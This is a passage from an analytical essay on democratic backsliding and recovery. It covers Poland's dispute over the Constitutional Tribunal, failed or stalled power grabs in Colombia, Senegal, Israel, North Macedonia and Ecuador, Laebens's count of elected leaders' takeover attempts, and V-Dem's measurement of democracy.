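PiS, or people it put in place or supported, can stop every strictly legal attempt to restore the courts. A statute needs Nawrocki's signature, and he or PiS can ask the Tribunal to strike it down. A constitutional amendment needs 307 votes in the Sejm, so PiS's deputies can block it alone. Some politicians want a "constitutional reset" in which the Sejm, the Senate and the president would jointly choose a new Tribunal, but Kaczyński told a rally in late November that he would accept no resets.

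Scheppele's defence of Magyar, that reformers who always obey an autocrat's rules may never get past them, fits Poland even better than Hungary. In 2022, the European law specialists Armin von Bogdandy and Luke Dimitrios Spieker similarly proposed that a new Hungarian government could set aside Orbán's entrenched laws where they violated the EU's basic values, because EU law takes precedence. This argument has a firmer basis in Poland, since the European courts have already ruled against particular bodies and appointments there. Poland's ombudsman, Sylwia Gregorczyk-Abram, says that loyalty to the constitution does not mean standing by while others destroy the institutions meant to protect it. She defends the new judges in Rzeczpospolita's *RPO* (2026), but says they must stay within constitutional limits. Several former presidents of the Tribunal also supported the change of leadership.

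Other lawyers who want the Tribunal restored object to the method. The Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights in Warsaw called the legal basis for the suspensions doubtful and urged cross-party agreement, according to iDNES.cz's *Bývalí předsedové polského ústavního soudu podpořili změny ve vedení. Naopak kritizovali Nawrockého* (2026). In December 2024 the Venice Commission had warned against dismissing the whole Tribunal, though it accepted the removal of judges who had taken seats that were already filled. Freeman favours repair within the inherited constitution because he considers it more feasible and less destabilizing than replacing the constitution, but he concedes from Ecuador's experience that repair may take far longer than the damage did.

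The coalition also risks retaliation, a danger that Daly includes in his test for legitimate court-packing. Some of its methods already resemble PiS's. On 3 November eight judges declared that they were enough to pass resolutions for the whole Tribunal, a claim about as contestable as Przyłębska's selection by six judges in 2016. Kaczyński told the same rally that he hoped for a new constitution after the next election, or at least a new interpretation of the present one. If PiS wins, it can cite the coalition's methods as a precedent.

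Some of these departures from the rules are easier to justify than others. Seating the judges whom Nawrocki would not swear in has strong support, because the Sejm had the right to elect them and both Strasbourg and the Venice Commission backed them. That support doesn't by itself entitle one of those judges to suspend the Tribunal's president and have police keep him out. The suspension, like the liquidation of the broadcasters, rests mainly on the coalition's own reading of the law. Choosing a minister straight from Tusk's cabinet was unnecessary and made the new majority look as partisan as the old one.

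### Why Hungary has moved faster

The winners in the two countries had almost the same share of the vote.

| | Hungary, 2026 | Poland, since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Winners' share of the vote | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| Winners' seats | 141 of 199 | 248 of 460 |
| Seats needed to amend the constitution | 133 | 307 |
| President | Fidesz's choice, removed by amendment in July 2026 | Duda, then Nawrocki, each with a veto |
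| Constitutional court | New president and at least six new judges by November | Eight new judges, leadership disputed |

Magyar's changes took only months because Orbán's election law gave Magyar a two-thirds majority, enough to amend the constitution. Góralczyk (2026), in *Nowy rząd na Węgrzech odwraca system Viktora Orbána*, also attributes Hungary's speed to this majority, and notes that the pace of reform is already causing disputes. Sadurski points out that the 2026 result nearly reversed that of 2022, and the next party to win by that much could undo Magyar's work just as quickly.

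Poland's proportional system kept PiS from writing its own constitution, and it now leaves the coalition without the votes to remove the people PiS installed. However, PiS worked through ordinary statutes, which the coalition can repeal without amending the constitution if the president signs its laws. Much of the deadlock therefore results from the 2025 presidential runoff, which the coalition's candidate lost by less than two percentage points.

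The next parliamentary election is due in autumn 2027. If PiS can form a majority after that election, it will be able to pass laws with a president on its side, as it did in 2015, because Nawrocki's term runs until 2030.

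## Attempts that courts, protest and defecting allies stopped

Hitler, Orbán, Erdoğan and Kaczyński all captured institutions that were supposed to check them. Studying only successful attempts like these can mislead. If all four men faced a divided opposition, that explains little unless oppositions were more united in countries where the attempt failed. Laebens finds this bias throughout the research, which concentrates on dramatic cases such as Venezuela, Turkey and Hungary and pays little attention to leaders who tried and failed. The remedy is to compare failed attempts with successful ones that began in similar conditions. Colombia, Senegal, Israel, North Macedonia and Ecuador each had an attempt that failed or stalled.

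### Colombia's third-term referendum

Álvaro Uribe became Colombia's president in 2002 and was popular for reducing kidnappings and murders. The constitution allowed only one term until his allies in Congress amended it, a change the Constitutional Court approved by 7 votes to 2 in 2005. He won a second term in 2006. In August 2008 his supporters submitted a petition for a referendum that would let him run a third time, in 2010.

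His opponents held only about a quarter of the seats in Congress, so they tried to delay the bill. Gamboa (2017), in *Opposition at the Margins*, describes them demanding roll-call votes on almost everything and even a minute's silence for a congressman who had recently died. The bill did not leave Congress until September 2009. During the delay, corruption scandals damaged the government, and opposition deputies gathered evidence about who had paid for the petition.

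On 26 February 2010 the court struck down the referendum law, again by 7 to 2. The Corte Constitucional's *Comunicado No. 9* (2010) lists the reasons:

- The petition's promoters had spent more than six times the legal limit and taken single donations almost thirty times the permitted size, through an association they controlled.
- Congress began its debate without the registrar's certificate that the campaign had followed the rules.
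- Voters had signed a text that would have let Uribe return only after a term out of office, and a Senate committee rewrote it.
- The lower house met at five past midnight, hours before the government published the decree that called the session.
- Five deputies had voted against the instructions of their party, Cambio Radical, which made their votes invalid.

The last point alone would have defeated the bill, because it had passed with 85 votes, one more than it needed (Botero 2010, *Flash Report*). The court also held that a third term would upset the separation of powers, and that Congress may amend the constitution but not replace it. Gamboa thinks the procedural faults mattered more, since the judges often disagreed about this limit on Congress and a ruling based on it alone would have left them exposed to a very popular president. Opposition deputies had put many of the faults on record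 so that the judges could use them.

Uribe had nominated three of the nine judges, and two of those three voted in his favor. He told the country on television that he respected the decision, the Nevada Appeal reported in *Colombia court blocks Uribe from seeking 3rd term*. The presidential election was three months away, too soon for another attempt.

### Why Venezuela went the other way

Gamboa compares Uribe with Hugo Chávez, who governed Venezuela from 1999 to 2013. Both took office during crises that had discredited the old parties, and both tried to weaken courts and congress. In her view, Chávez was initially weaker than Uribe. His approval rating was 35 percent in February 2002, and his opponents had a third of the seats in the assembly, friends in the army, most of the private media and influence over the state oil company, PDVSA. She attributes his success to his opponents' subsequent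 actions.

She sorts opposition tactics by their method and their goal:

| | Moderate goal: stop or soften a measure | Radical goal: remove the president before his term ends |
|---|---|---|
| Through institutions | Elections, lawsuits, lobbying, obstruction in congress | Impeachment, recall referendum |
| Outside institutions | Protests, strikes or boycotts against a measure | Coups, guerrilla war, or protests, strikes and boycotts meant to force him out |

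Gamboa argues that opponents help an elected president when they try to remove him by methods outside institutions. A president who wants to look democratic needs an excuse to jail opponents or purge an agency, and a failed attempt to overthrow him provides one. Opponents who stick to courts and elections give him no such excuse, and they keep seats they can use to obstruct his later, more dangerous proposals.

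Venezuela's opposition used risky tactics against Hugo Chávez three times. In April 2002 its leaders turned a mass protest into a coup, closed the assembly and annulled the constitution. Chávez returned to power within two days. By June his approval had risen to 45 percent, and by September about 200 military officers had been demoted, dismissed or retired. That December the opposition called a strike, then extended it indefinitely to try to force him to resign. He fired some 18,000 employees of the state oil company, PDVSA, and replaced them with loyalists. Polls suggested the opposition could have won about 30 percent of the seats in the 2005 legislative election, but it boycotted the vote and Chávez's side took them all.

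The opposition's minority in the assembly had been useful because it could delay government bills. For over a year, it held up a law that would give Chávez control of the supreme court. The law passed in 2004 and, as Freeman notes, raised the number of judges from 20 to 32. Gamboa calculates that a government bill took an average of 217 days to pass the assembly before the boycott and 37 days after it.

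Boycotts sometimes work, though. In 2003 Colombia's opposition urged voters to stay home for a referendum on shrinking Congress. It was trying to defeat a proposal rather than drive Uribe from office, and the rules set a turnout threshold. Most of the questions failed because too few people voted.

### Objections to Gamboa's theory

In 1999 and 2000, well before the coup, a commission made up mostly of Chávez's allies dismissed judges and members of congress. Colombians could rely on lawsuits because they had an independent court. Gamboa answers that half of Venezuela's top judges sided with the opposition in 2002, and that the court cleared the coup's officers that August. This is a good point, but an evenly divided court still gave the opposition a worse chance of winning than Colombia's did.

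Oil is another possible explanation. World prices rose after 2003, and Chávez spent the extra revenue on social programmes shortly before he faced a recall referendum in 2004. Gamboa is right that the strike gave Chávez control of PDVSA, but the opposition did not cause the price rise. Chávez may also have been more determined than Uribe, in which case the coup changed his timing more than his direction. Many of the people Gamboa interviewed thought that a more patient opposition could have stopped or slowed him, but they were judging with hindsight.

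The theory also has exceptions. Daniel Ortega in Nicaragua and Juan Orlando Hernández in Honduras mostly faced opponents who worked within institutions, and both still turned their countries into competitive authoritarian regimes. Gamboa limits her claim to countries that have basic democratic institutions and audiences at home or abroad that care about democracy. Ortega's party already shared control of the courts when he took office in 2007.

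Turkey fits better, since the failed coup of 2016 gave Erdoğan grounds for a purge far larger than Chávez's. But soldiers attempted that coup and the opposition parties condemned it, so those parties suffered for a decision they had not made. The safest conclusion from Venezuela is that its opposition wasted resources it could have kept, but it is much harder to say whether keeping them would have saved Venezuelan democracy.

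### Senegal's postponed election

President Macky Sall had governed Senegal since 2012 and had promised not to seek a third term. On 3 February 2024, hours before the campaign officially began, he cancelled the presidential election planned for 25 February. He cited a dispute over alleged corruption among members of the Constitutional Council, which had disqualified several candidates. Two days later gendarmes removed opposition deputies from the National Assembly, and the remaining members voted 105 to 1 to hold the election on 15 December, which would have kept Sall in office in the meantime. Police broke up protests in which at least three people died.

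On 15 February the council annulled both the new law and Sall's decree, because the constitution does not let parliament lengthen a president's term. Sall said he would comply but set no date. Participants in a national dialogue he organized then proposed voting in June, but the council ruled that the election had to take place before his term ended on 2 April. The government chose 24 March. Bassirou Diomaye Faye, an opposition candidate who had left prison ten days earlier, won in the first round with 54 percent, and Sall handed over power on time.

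Senegal is a difficult case for any theory that relies on judges the leader did not choose. The president appoints all seven members of the council, and after twelve years in office Sall had appointed all of them. Their six-year terms cannot be renewed, so they had nothing further to gain from him. Freeman similarly argues that loyal appointees in captured institutions may in time pursue their own goals.

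### Israel's judicial overhaul

In January 2023, days after Benjamin Netanyahu's coalition took office, Justice Minister Yariv Levin announced a plan to give the government a majority on the committee that selects judges. The plan would also let a bare majority of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, override Supreme Court rulings. Israel has no second chamber and no single written constitution, so the court is the main check on a government with a majority.

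The bills kept advancing for almost three months, although hundreds of thousands of people protested every week. On 25 March Defence Minister Yoav Gallant, a former general and a member of Netanyahu's party, called for a halt because the dispute was dividing the army. Many reservists had said they would stop volunteering. Netanyahu announced the next day that he was firing Gallant. Crowds blocked highways that night, and in the morning the main trade union federation called a general strike that stopped flights from the country's largest airport. Netanyahu suspended the plan that evening, and Gallant kept his job.

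Despite the protests, parliament passed a narrower law in July that barred courts from overturning government decisions for being unreasonable. The vote was 64 to 0, with the opposition boycotting. The Supreme Court struck the law down 8 to 7 on 1 January 2024. Twelve of the fifteen judges also held that the court could review Basic Laws, which serve as Israel's constitution. Two of the eight judges in the majority had retired in October and could sign rulings for only three months after retiring. If the court had waited until late January, the other thirteen judges would have upheld the law 7 to 6.

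Judges and protesters slowed the overhaul and made it milder, but they did not end it. The government did not reinstate the law. In March 2025, however, the Knesset changed the judicial selection committee by 67 votes to 1, with most of the opposition absent. The change gave politicians more influence over appointments, though a new Supreme Court judge would need the support of at least one member chosen by the coalition and one chosen by the opposition. It applies only from the next Knesset, which voters had to elect by 27 October 2026. In August 2025 the cabinet voted to dismiss the attorney general, but the court blocked the dismissal.

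### North Macedonia's wiretaps

Nikola Gruevski had been prime minister for almost nine years when Zoran Zaev, the opposition leader, began playing recordings of officials' phone calls to the public in February 2015. Members of the security service had leaked the recordings. Zaev said the government had illegally tapped about 20,000 people. People on the tapes appeared to discuss rigging elections and influencing judges. Gruevski blamed foreign spies. Prosecutors had already charged Zaev with plotting a coup.

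In May a recording suggested that officials had covered up a killing by a policeman, and protesters filled the streets and later camped outside the government's offices. The interior minister and the head of the secret police resigned. That summer the European Union, which the country wanted to join, brokered a deal under which Gruevski would resign before an early election, opposition politicians would take over some ministries, and a special prosecutor would investigate the recordings. He stepped down in January 2016.

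In March the Constitutional Court lifted limits on pardons, and in April this allowed President Gjorge Ivanov, an ally of Gruevski, to pardon 56 people linked to the scandal. Demonstrators protested for weeks, throwing paint at public buildings, and Ivanov withdrew the pardons. Gruevski's party still won the most seats in the December election, 51 to 49 for Zaev's party. It lost power because its coalition partner since 2008, a party of the ethnic Albanian minority, switched sides. A mob stormed parliament in April 2017 and injured Zaev, who became prime minister the next month. Gruevski later fled to Hungary to avoid a prison sentence, and Orbán's government gave him asylum.

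Zaev's campaign went against Gamboa's advice: his party had boycotted parliament since 2014, and its supporters protested to force out a prime minister in mid-term. The campaign probably succeeded because the recordings discredited Gruevski more than the boycott discredited Zaev, and because the EU offered both sides a way to settle the dispute through an election. University of Notre Dame's *Lessons from Venezuela’s democratic collapse* quotes Gamboa herself as saying that Venezuela's opposition would probably be stronger if it combined institutional and other methods.

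### Ecuador's disloyal successor

Rafael Correa, Ecuador's president from 2007 to 2017, controlled the courts for years. Freeman describes a judicial council that could remove judges for "inexcusable error" and that suspended or fired hundreds of them. In 2015 Correa's party abolished presidential term limits. A transitional clause kept him out of the 2017 race, but he could have returned in 2021. In 2017 he backed his former vice-president, Lenín Moreno, who won narrowly.

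Moreno broke with Correa within months. In August 2017 he stripped Vice-President Jorge Glas of his duties. Glas was a Correa loyalist, and a court convicted him of corruption that December. Moreno then called a referendum by decree without waiting for the Constitutional Court's approval, arguing that the court had missed its deadline. In February 2018, 64 percent of voters restored the term limit, and 63 percent approved replacing the council that chose many of the country's senior officials. The temporary council that took over dismissed the whole Constitutional Court.

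Correa had made the presidency very powerful and then handed it to Moreno. Correa's party split, and his opponents in congress had reason to work with Moreno. In 2020 a court sentenced Correa to eight years in prison for corruption. The conviction bars him from office, and he calls the case persecution. Moreno's methods raise the same doubts as the coalition's in Poland, since he removed captured judges by a legally doubtful route.

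### What the five cases have in common

| Country | Top court ruled against the leader | Allies who broke away | Large protests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | Yes, 7–2 | Cambio Radical, formerly in Uribe's coalition | No |
| Senegal | Yes, twice | None who decided the outcome | Yes |
| Israel | Yes, 8–7 | Defence minister, reservists | Yes |
| North Macedonia | No | Security officers, later the coalition partner | Yes |
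| Ecuador | No | The president's chosen successor | Not decisive |

No single condition appears in every row. Courts stopped the leader where they could still rule against him. In North Macedonia and Ecuador, where the leader had a friendly court, people from his own camp stopped him instead. In these countries and in Israel, the people who resisted had leverage that the leader couldn't easily take away. Moreno held the presidency, the Albanian party in North Macedonia had its own voters, and Israel's air force could not quickly replace its reserve pilots. North Macedonia's leader also couldn't easily undo the leak of the recordings.

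Resistance can succeed even when it comes late. Only Netanyahu met it at the start of a term, while the other four leaders had governed for between eight and twelve years. In that time, Uribe and Sall had failed to secure a court that would approve their next step. *Designing Resistance* (Bisarya and Rogers 2023) recommends building delays into lawmaking, because governments of this kind sometimes push changes through in days. Colombia's experience supports this recommendation, since a year of obstruction used up the time Uribe needed. The paper also argues that a determined leader with enough popular support will get past any institution. Uribe had that support and was still stopped, so either the paper is too pessimistic or he was less determined than his critics feared.

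Protest had its clearest effect when others acted at the same time. In Israel, twelve weeks of marches did not stop the bills. A minister's dissent, the reservists' refusals and a general strike then stopped them within three days, though the marches probably encouraged all three.

### Why a ruler obeys a court

Courts have no army to enforce their rulings, so a ruler who loses a case can ignore the ruling if enough officials go along with him. A blog post signed JRF (2010), *Colombian Judges Stop Álvaro Uribe’s Reelection Plans*, contrasts Uribe with two presidents who refused to accept defeat in court. Alberto Fujimori had the judges who ruled against his third term in Peru impeached. In Niger, Mamadou Tandja disbanded the constitutional court when it ruled against him in 2009, and soldiers overthrew him eight days before the Colombian judges ruled against Uribe.

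Leaders find it harder to ignore a court ruling when inaction works against them. Uribe needed election officials to organize a referendum that the court had just declared illegal and then to put him on the ballot, so his bid would fail if they did nothing. In Poland, inaction helped the government, which could leave the Constitutional Tribunal's rulings unpublished. Sall could also have stalled, but his term ended on 2 April, and after that soldiers and civil servants would have had good reason to doubt that he was still president.

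Leaving office was also bearable for both men. Uribe's former defence minister, Juan Manuel Santos, was a strong candidate to succeed him and won. Sall's prime minister ran in Senegal but lost. A leader who expects prison has much more reason to try to stay in office. Officials and citizens may also learn from a ruling that others will refuse to cooperate. Formal models treat this coordination problem in detail.

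Uribe may have obeyed out of calculation or because he accepted that the court had the last word. His public statement fits both explanations equally well, and the other evidence doesn't prove that he was calculating.

### What five cases can't settle

The conditions occurred together, which makes their separate effects hard to judge. In Israel, Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023 and the war that followed ended the mass protests and took the overhaul off the agenda for a time, so it is impossible to know whether the government would have obeyed the 8–7 ruling in peacetime. In North Macedonia, the tapes, the protests and EU pressure all worked against the government in the same months.

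These classifications can also change. Riedl and colleagues chose fifteen countries by outcome, of which five had recovered, five had a weakened democracy and five had become authoritarian. Several in the weakened group later recovered or got much worse. Israel's classification could easily change too, depending on how its new committee appoints judges.

Studying only cases where someone stopped the leader creates a selection bias, just as studying only leaders who succeeded does. It leaves out courts that ruled against a leader but failed to stop him, as in Niger and Poland, and protests that changed little, such as those over Gezi Park in Turkey. Laebens's count partly avoids this problem because it includes failures.

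## How often elected leaders who try it succeed

By Laebens's count, roughly one attempt in four succeeds. Of the 26 leaders on her list, 22 had lost power or secured it by 2023. Six of those 22 had achieved an incumbent takeover, eleven had left because they lost an election or reached a term limit, and five had fallen in other ways. The rate depends on which attempts count and how long a leader must stay in power to qualify as a success. Events since 2023 have overturned some of her results.

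### From 12 indicators to 26 attempts

Laebens started with 12 V-Dem indicators, each an expert rating of one practice. Five concern horizontal accountability: compliance with the high court, that court's independence, purges of judges, investigations by the legislature, and oversight by bodies such as ombudsmen. Seven concern vertical accountability: harassment of journalists, media censorship, repression of civic groups, the election authority's capacity, its autonomy, the voter register, and government intimidation at elections. She avoided V-Dem's composite indices because she was looking for signs of what leaders did rather than for countries that had become less democratic.

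A country became a candidate in a given year if at least one indicator in each group had fallen significantly within five years. V-Dem publishes an uncertainty range for every rating, and a fall counted as significant if the 68 percent ranges before and after it did not overlap. This threshold is fairly low, but a higher one would miss more of the attempts that stalled early.

This produced 119 country-years, which she merged into 46 episodes. She removed 13 because the country was not a democracy or the leader was the first elected after authoritarian rule. For the other 33, she used Freedom House reports, press coverage and academic studies to find out what had caused the drop. In ten of them, the cause was something else, such as the corruption scandals and impeachment in Brazil before Jair Bolsonaro took office.

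She added three leaders to the remaining 23 because the indicators had missed them. She took Álvaro Uribe of Colombia and Hipólito Mejía of the Dominican Republic from other scholars' studies of presidents who sought more power or longer terms, and Andrej Babiš of Czechia from research on parliamentary countries.

Reading the cases matters because a falling score doesn't show who caused the fall, but it also makes the list depend on her judgement. She tested one choice by using a different classification of which countries were democracies. This added six leaders, but only one, Robert Kocharyan of Armenia, did severe damage, so her conclusions barely changed.

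### The results in 2023

The six takeovers were by Hugo Chávez, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Viktor Orbán, Daniel Ortega of Nicaragua, Aleksandar Vučić of Serbia and Patrice Talon of Benin. Democracy broke down in seven of the 22 concluded cases: these six and Bolivia, where the opposition took power with military support in 2019 and elections resumed the next year.

Time in office made a large difference. Nine leaders stayed for more than two terms, and five of them achieved a takeover. Three others lost power in irregular ways, and Narendra Modi's case in India was still open. Talon was the only leader to achieve a takeover sooner, which he did by banning or co-opting his rivals. Laebens thought leaders who had become this dominant were unlikely to leave through elections. None on her list had done so by 2023, though Orbán later became the first.

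Leaders who failed risked prosecution and exile. Ten of the sixteen who had left office faced criminal charges, mostly for abusing their power, though the corruption cases against Babiš and Jacob Zuma of South Africa predated their time in office. Rodrigo Duterte of the Philippines became at least the eleventh in 2025, when police arrested him on a warrant from the International Criminal Court. Laebens concludes that a leader who attempted aggrandizement was about as likely to end up in exile as to become an autocrat. This slightly overstates the risk of exile, since she lists four exiles and six autocrats, and one of the exiles, Evo Morales, had returned to Bolivia in 2020. The risk of prosecution may deter leaders from trying, but it also gives those who have already started a strong reason to stay in power.

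### The list in late 2026

The table below updates her results. The second column shows how much the Liberal Democracy Index changed during the leader's tenure, or up to 2022 if he was still in office. The last column uses the ratings for the end of 2025 from *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026). "Borderline" marks countries that could belong on the other side of the line between democracy and autocracy. A dash means the leader has not governed again.

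| Leader | Index change | Outcome in 2023 | Later events | Regime, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chávez, Venezuela | −0.48 | Takeover | Successor ruled until US forces captured him in January 2026 | Autocracy |
| Orbán, Hungary | −0.41 | Takeover | Lost the 2026 election | Autocracy |
| Kaczyński (PiS), Poland | −0.40 | Ongoing | Lost the 2023 election | Democracy |
| Erdoğan, Turkey | −0.38 | Takeover | Still president | Autocracy |
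| Ortega, Nicaragua | −0.30 | Takeover | In power at the end of 2025 | Autocracy |
| Talon, Benin | −0.27 | Takeover | Left in 2026; his finance minister succeeded him | Autocracy, borderline |
| Morales, Bolivia | −0.23 | Opposition takeover | – | Democracy |
| Modi, India | −0.21 | Ongoing | Won a third term in 2024 | Autocracy |
| Yanukovych, Ukraine | −0.20 | Opposition takeover | – | Autocracy |
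| Gruevski, North Macedonia | −0.19 | Resigned | – | Democracy, borderline |
| Vučić, Serbia | −0.17 | Takeover | In power at the end of 2025 | Autocracy |
| Duterte, Philippines | −0.15 | Term limit | – | Autocracy |
| Sata and Lungu, Zambia | −0.15 | Lost election | – | Autocracy, borderline |
| Correa, Ecuador | −0.12 | Stepped down | – | Democracy |
| Trump, United States | −0.11 | Lost election | President again since January 2025 | Democracy |
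| Bolsonaro, Brazil | −0.11 | Lost election | – | Democracy |
| Voronin, Moldova | −0.07 | Lost election | – | Democracy, borderline |
| Babiš, Czechia | −0.06 | Lost election | Prime minister again since December 2025 | Democracy |
| Medina, Dominican Republic | −0.05 | Term limit | – | Democracy |
| López Obrador, Mexico | −0.04 | Ongoing | Left at the term limit in 2024; an ally succeeded him | Autocracy, borderline |
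| Arroyo, Philippines | −0.04 | Term limit | – | Autocracy |
| Zuma, South Africa | −0.04 | Resigned | – | Democracy |
| Khama, Botswana | −0.03 | Term limit | – | Democracy |
| Mejía, Dominican Republic | −0.01 | Lost election | – | Democracy |
| Sall, Senegal | +0.02 | Ongoing | Left in 2024 | Democracy |
| Uribe, Colombia | +0.08 | Term limit | – | Democracy |

Four outcomes change. Orbán moves from takeover to electoral defeat, PiS lost an election, and Macky Sall and Andrés Manuel López Obrador left when their terms ended. Only Modi's case remains open. Five of the 25 concluded cases, or 20 percent, are now takeovers, and fifteen are exits through elections or term limits. Talon still counts as a takeover because Laebens's rule covers cases in which a leader hands power to a successor and keeps the regime going.

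Counting Mexico and India as takeovers would raise the rate to seven of 26, or 27 percent. Mexico could count because Laebens allows for a takeover by a party as well as by a person, and López Obrador's party still governs the country, which V-Dem now rates as a borderline autocracy. Laebens hesitated to call Modi's rule a takeover because India is so large and politically diverse.

A leader whose attempt fails can still return to office, as Donald Trump and Babiš did. Their new terms would be separate cases with no outcome yet, so the recount excludes them.

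### What counts as success

| Test | Leaders who pass | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years or more in office | 11 of 26 | 42% |
| Takeover, as Laebens judged it in 2023 | 6 of 22 | 27% |
| Takeover, on the 2026 recount | 5 of 25 | 20% |
| Keeping power after losing a national election | 1 of 9 | 11% |

Years in office is the easiest test of success and the least informative. Three of the eleven leaders who pass it (Sall, Talon and Ian Khama of Botswana) left after the two terms the law allowed.

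Losing an election is a better test, because a leader who stays on after a clear defeat has escaped vertical accountability. Eight of the nine leaders who lost an election gave up power, although Trump first tried to overturn the result. The exception, Erdoğan, kept power through the repeat election of November 2015. Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro, also stayed in office in 2024 after the opposition published tally sheets showing that it had won. But this test misses leaders who prevent a fair vote, such as Ortega, who jailed his main rivals before the 2021 election.

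No leader on the list can be shown to have permanent control. Erdoğan has governed since 2003 and Ortega since 2007, but Orbán's system also looked secure until about two years before it fell.

### Does democracy come back?

Democracy doesn't always recover after such a leader fails. V-Dem rated 11 of the 24 countries in the table as autocracies at the end of 2025, including Zambia and the Philippines, where the leaders listed had left office years earlier.

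*When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) directly measures recoveries, or "U-turns". It uses V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index, which also runs from 0 to 1. A decline counts as an episode once it adds up to at least 0.1, and it becomes a turnaround if a rise of at least 0.1 begins within five years of the decline's end. Most turnarounds are U-shaped, meaning the country finishes within 0.1 of its starting score, and the rest end clearly higher or lower.

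The study found 98 turnarounds among 204 finished episodes between 1900 and 2022, or 48 percent. Since the mid-1990s, 32 of 46 episodes were turnarounds, or 70 percent. The published version, *When autocratization is reversed* (2025), adds a year of data and reports 52 percent for the full period and 73 percent for the recent one. It also finds that 90 percent of turnarounds restored or improved the earlier level of democracy.

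*U-turns – The Hope for Democratic Resilience*, a 2025 policy brief from the V-Dem Institute, reports that democracy broke down in 41 (84 percent) of the 49 concluded episodes that began in democracies after 1993. This finding and the figures above can both be correct because many breakdowns are short. According to the brief, 54 percent of the breakdowns in this period ended in a U-turn.

The 84 percent is also far above Laebens's figure of 32 percent, or seven breakdowns in 22 cases. One reason is that V-Dem includes a country only after its score has dropped by 0.1, which leaves out most leaders who failed early. A similar cutoff, a fall of at least 0.1 in the Liberal Democracy Index, leaves 16 leaders in Laebens's table. Fourteen of those cases had concluded by 2023, and democracy broke down in seven of them, or half. The rest of the gap probably comes from coups, which V-Dem includes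 and Laebens does not, and from countries that fell below the cutoff for democracy only briefly.

According to the same brief, recovery becomes close to impossible after ten years of decline. No democracy had regained its earlier level after that long, except possibly Bolivia. Hungary is now a test of this claim. Voters removed Orbán after sixteen years, but it will take several years of ratings to show whether the country returns to its 2010 level.

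Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, object to how V-Dem counts recovery. Of 68 U-shaped turnarounds between 1900 and 2022, 36 began and ended in countries that were not democracies. The count also combines events as different as the liberation of the Netherlands from German occupation and South Korea's recovery from an overreaching president.

Bianchi and colleagues' main complaint is that recent recoveries don't last. They checked whether countries that returned to democracy kept their new level of democracy for five years. Before 1994, 82 percent did. Of the 21 cases since then, only Mali and Malawi did, and both stopped being democracies in the sixth year. This is probably the research behind the 90 percent relapse rate that Scheppele cites in discussing Hungary. Bianchi and colleagues blame the relapses on officials left over from the old government,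 new leaders who keep the powers they inherit, and weaker international support for democracy.

The objection about countries that were never democratic is sound, but the relapse rate is less reliable. Five of the 21 recoveries ended in 2022, too late to judge whether they lasted, so the success rate is two of 16, or 12.5 percent, not the article's 10.5 percent. The test is also strict, because a country fails if its score drops by more than 0.05, half the decline V-Dem requires to record a new episode. Some of these "failures" may therefore be fairly small setbacks.

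A simpler check, counting recent recoveries, gives more reason for hope. Democracy Digest's *International support can fuel democratic resurgence* lists eight, five of them in countries on Laebens's list: Bolivia, Ecuador, Moldova, North Macedonia and Zambia. At the end of 2025, V-Dem still rated all five except Zambia as democracies, though Moldova and North Macedonia were borderline.

### Why the true rate is uncertain

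Attempts that courts or allies block at once may be missing from the data, because a plan that never takes effect doesn't change the experts' ratings. All three leaders whom Laebens added by hand had failed. Without them, the 2023 rate would have been six of 19, or 32 percent. If she missed ten more such failures, the true rate would be six of 32, or 19 percent.

Leaving out new democracies could raise or lower the success rate. Laebens names four leaders excluded for this reason: Alexander Lukashenko, who has ruled Belarus since 1994, and Vladimír Mečiar in Slovakia, Abdoulaye Wade in Senegal and Didier Ratsiraka in Madagascar, who all lost power.

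The study also stops in 2019, so it leaves out Nayib Bukele, who took office in El Salvador that year, and the later decline in Georgia. V-Dem now rates both countries as autocracies. Counting both as takeovers would raise the 2026 rate to seven of 27, or 26 percent. But a fair update would also have to look for recent failures, such as Janez Janša, whom Slovenians voted out in 2022.

Counting cases before they are finished also overstates the failure rate, because leaders who fail usually do so sooner than those who succeed. Mejía lost office after four years, whereas Laebens thinks a takeover normally needs at least two terms. Cases counted as successes can later become failures, as Orbán's did.

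The sample is also small. Five takeovers in 25 cases would be consistent with a true rate of about 9 to 39 percent even if the cases were independent, and they are not, because leaders copy one another. Laebens suggests that some leaders may have seen a takeover succeed abroad and overestimated their own chances, which would make later attempts less likely to succeed.

Past failures may also be a poor guide to how a more careful leader would fare. *Democracy in Trouble* (Williamson, Akor and Edgell 2024) compared democracies that survived with similar ones that broke down. Leaders in the surviving democracies had made serious mistakes, such as major policy blunders, while leaders in the others had mostly avoided them or limited the damage. If that is right, the failure rate partly reflects the leaders' competence, not just the strength of the institutions they faced. But mistakes are easier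 to identify after a defeat. Orbán's election law, for example, looked like a mistake only once it had helped his opponents.

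## Democracy ratings, the United States and the dispute over measurement

Laebens's count of attempts and the studies of recovery both rely on V-Dem's expert ratings. If experts have simply become gloomier over the past decade, some of the declines in those studies never happened. The United States is a good test of this. V-Dem recorded the largest one-year fall in the country's rating in its history in 2025, and in November 2026 voters gave both houses of Congress to the opposition.

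### How answers become scores

V-Dem aims for at least five experts on a country to answer each question, usually on a scale from 0 to 4. One question, for example, is how often the government complies with important high court decisions it disagrees with. Experts use the scale differently, so one may answer "usually" where another would answer "about half the time". A statistical model therefore estimates how strict each expert is, and gives less weight to experts whose answers fit poorly with everyone else's. To make countries comparable, V-Dem also has some experts rate several countries or the same invented examples. The model produces a best estimate and a range around it, which is wider when there are few experts or they disagree.

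V-Dem then combines the estimates into indices. If E is the Electoral Democracy Index and L is a score for courts, legislature and civil liberties, the Liberal Democracy Index is:

0.25 × E^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × E^1.585 × L

The last term multiplies the two parts, so a country with good elections and weak courts scores lower than it would on a simple average. E covers freedom of expression and association as well as the conduct of elections.

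In their 2026 report for V-Dem, Nord and colleagues count 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. By their figures, 74 percent of the world's people live in autocracies, and 44 countries are becoming less democratic and 18 more democratic. Many countries are close to the dividing line, so the number of democracies could be from 74 to 95. V-Dem rates India as an autocracy, and if India counted as a democracy, the share of people living in autocracies would be about 56 percent.

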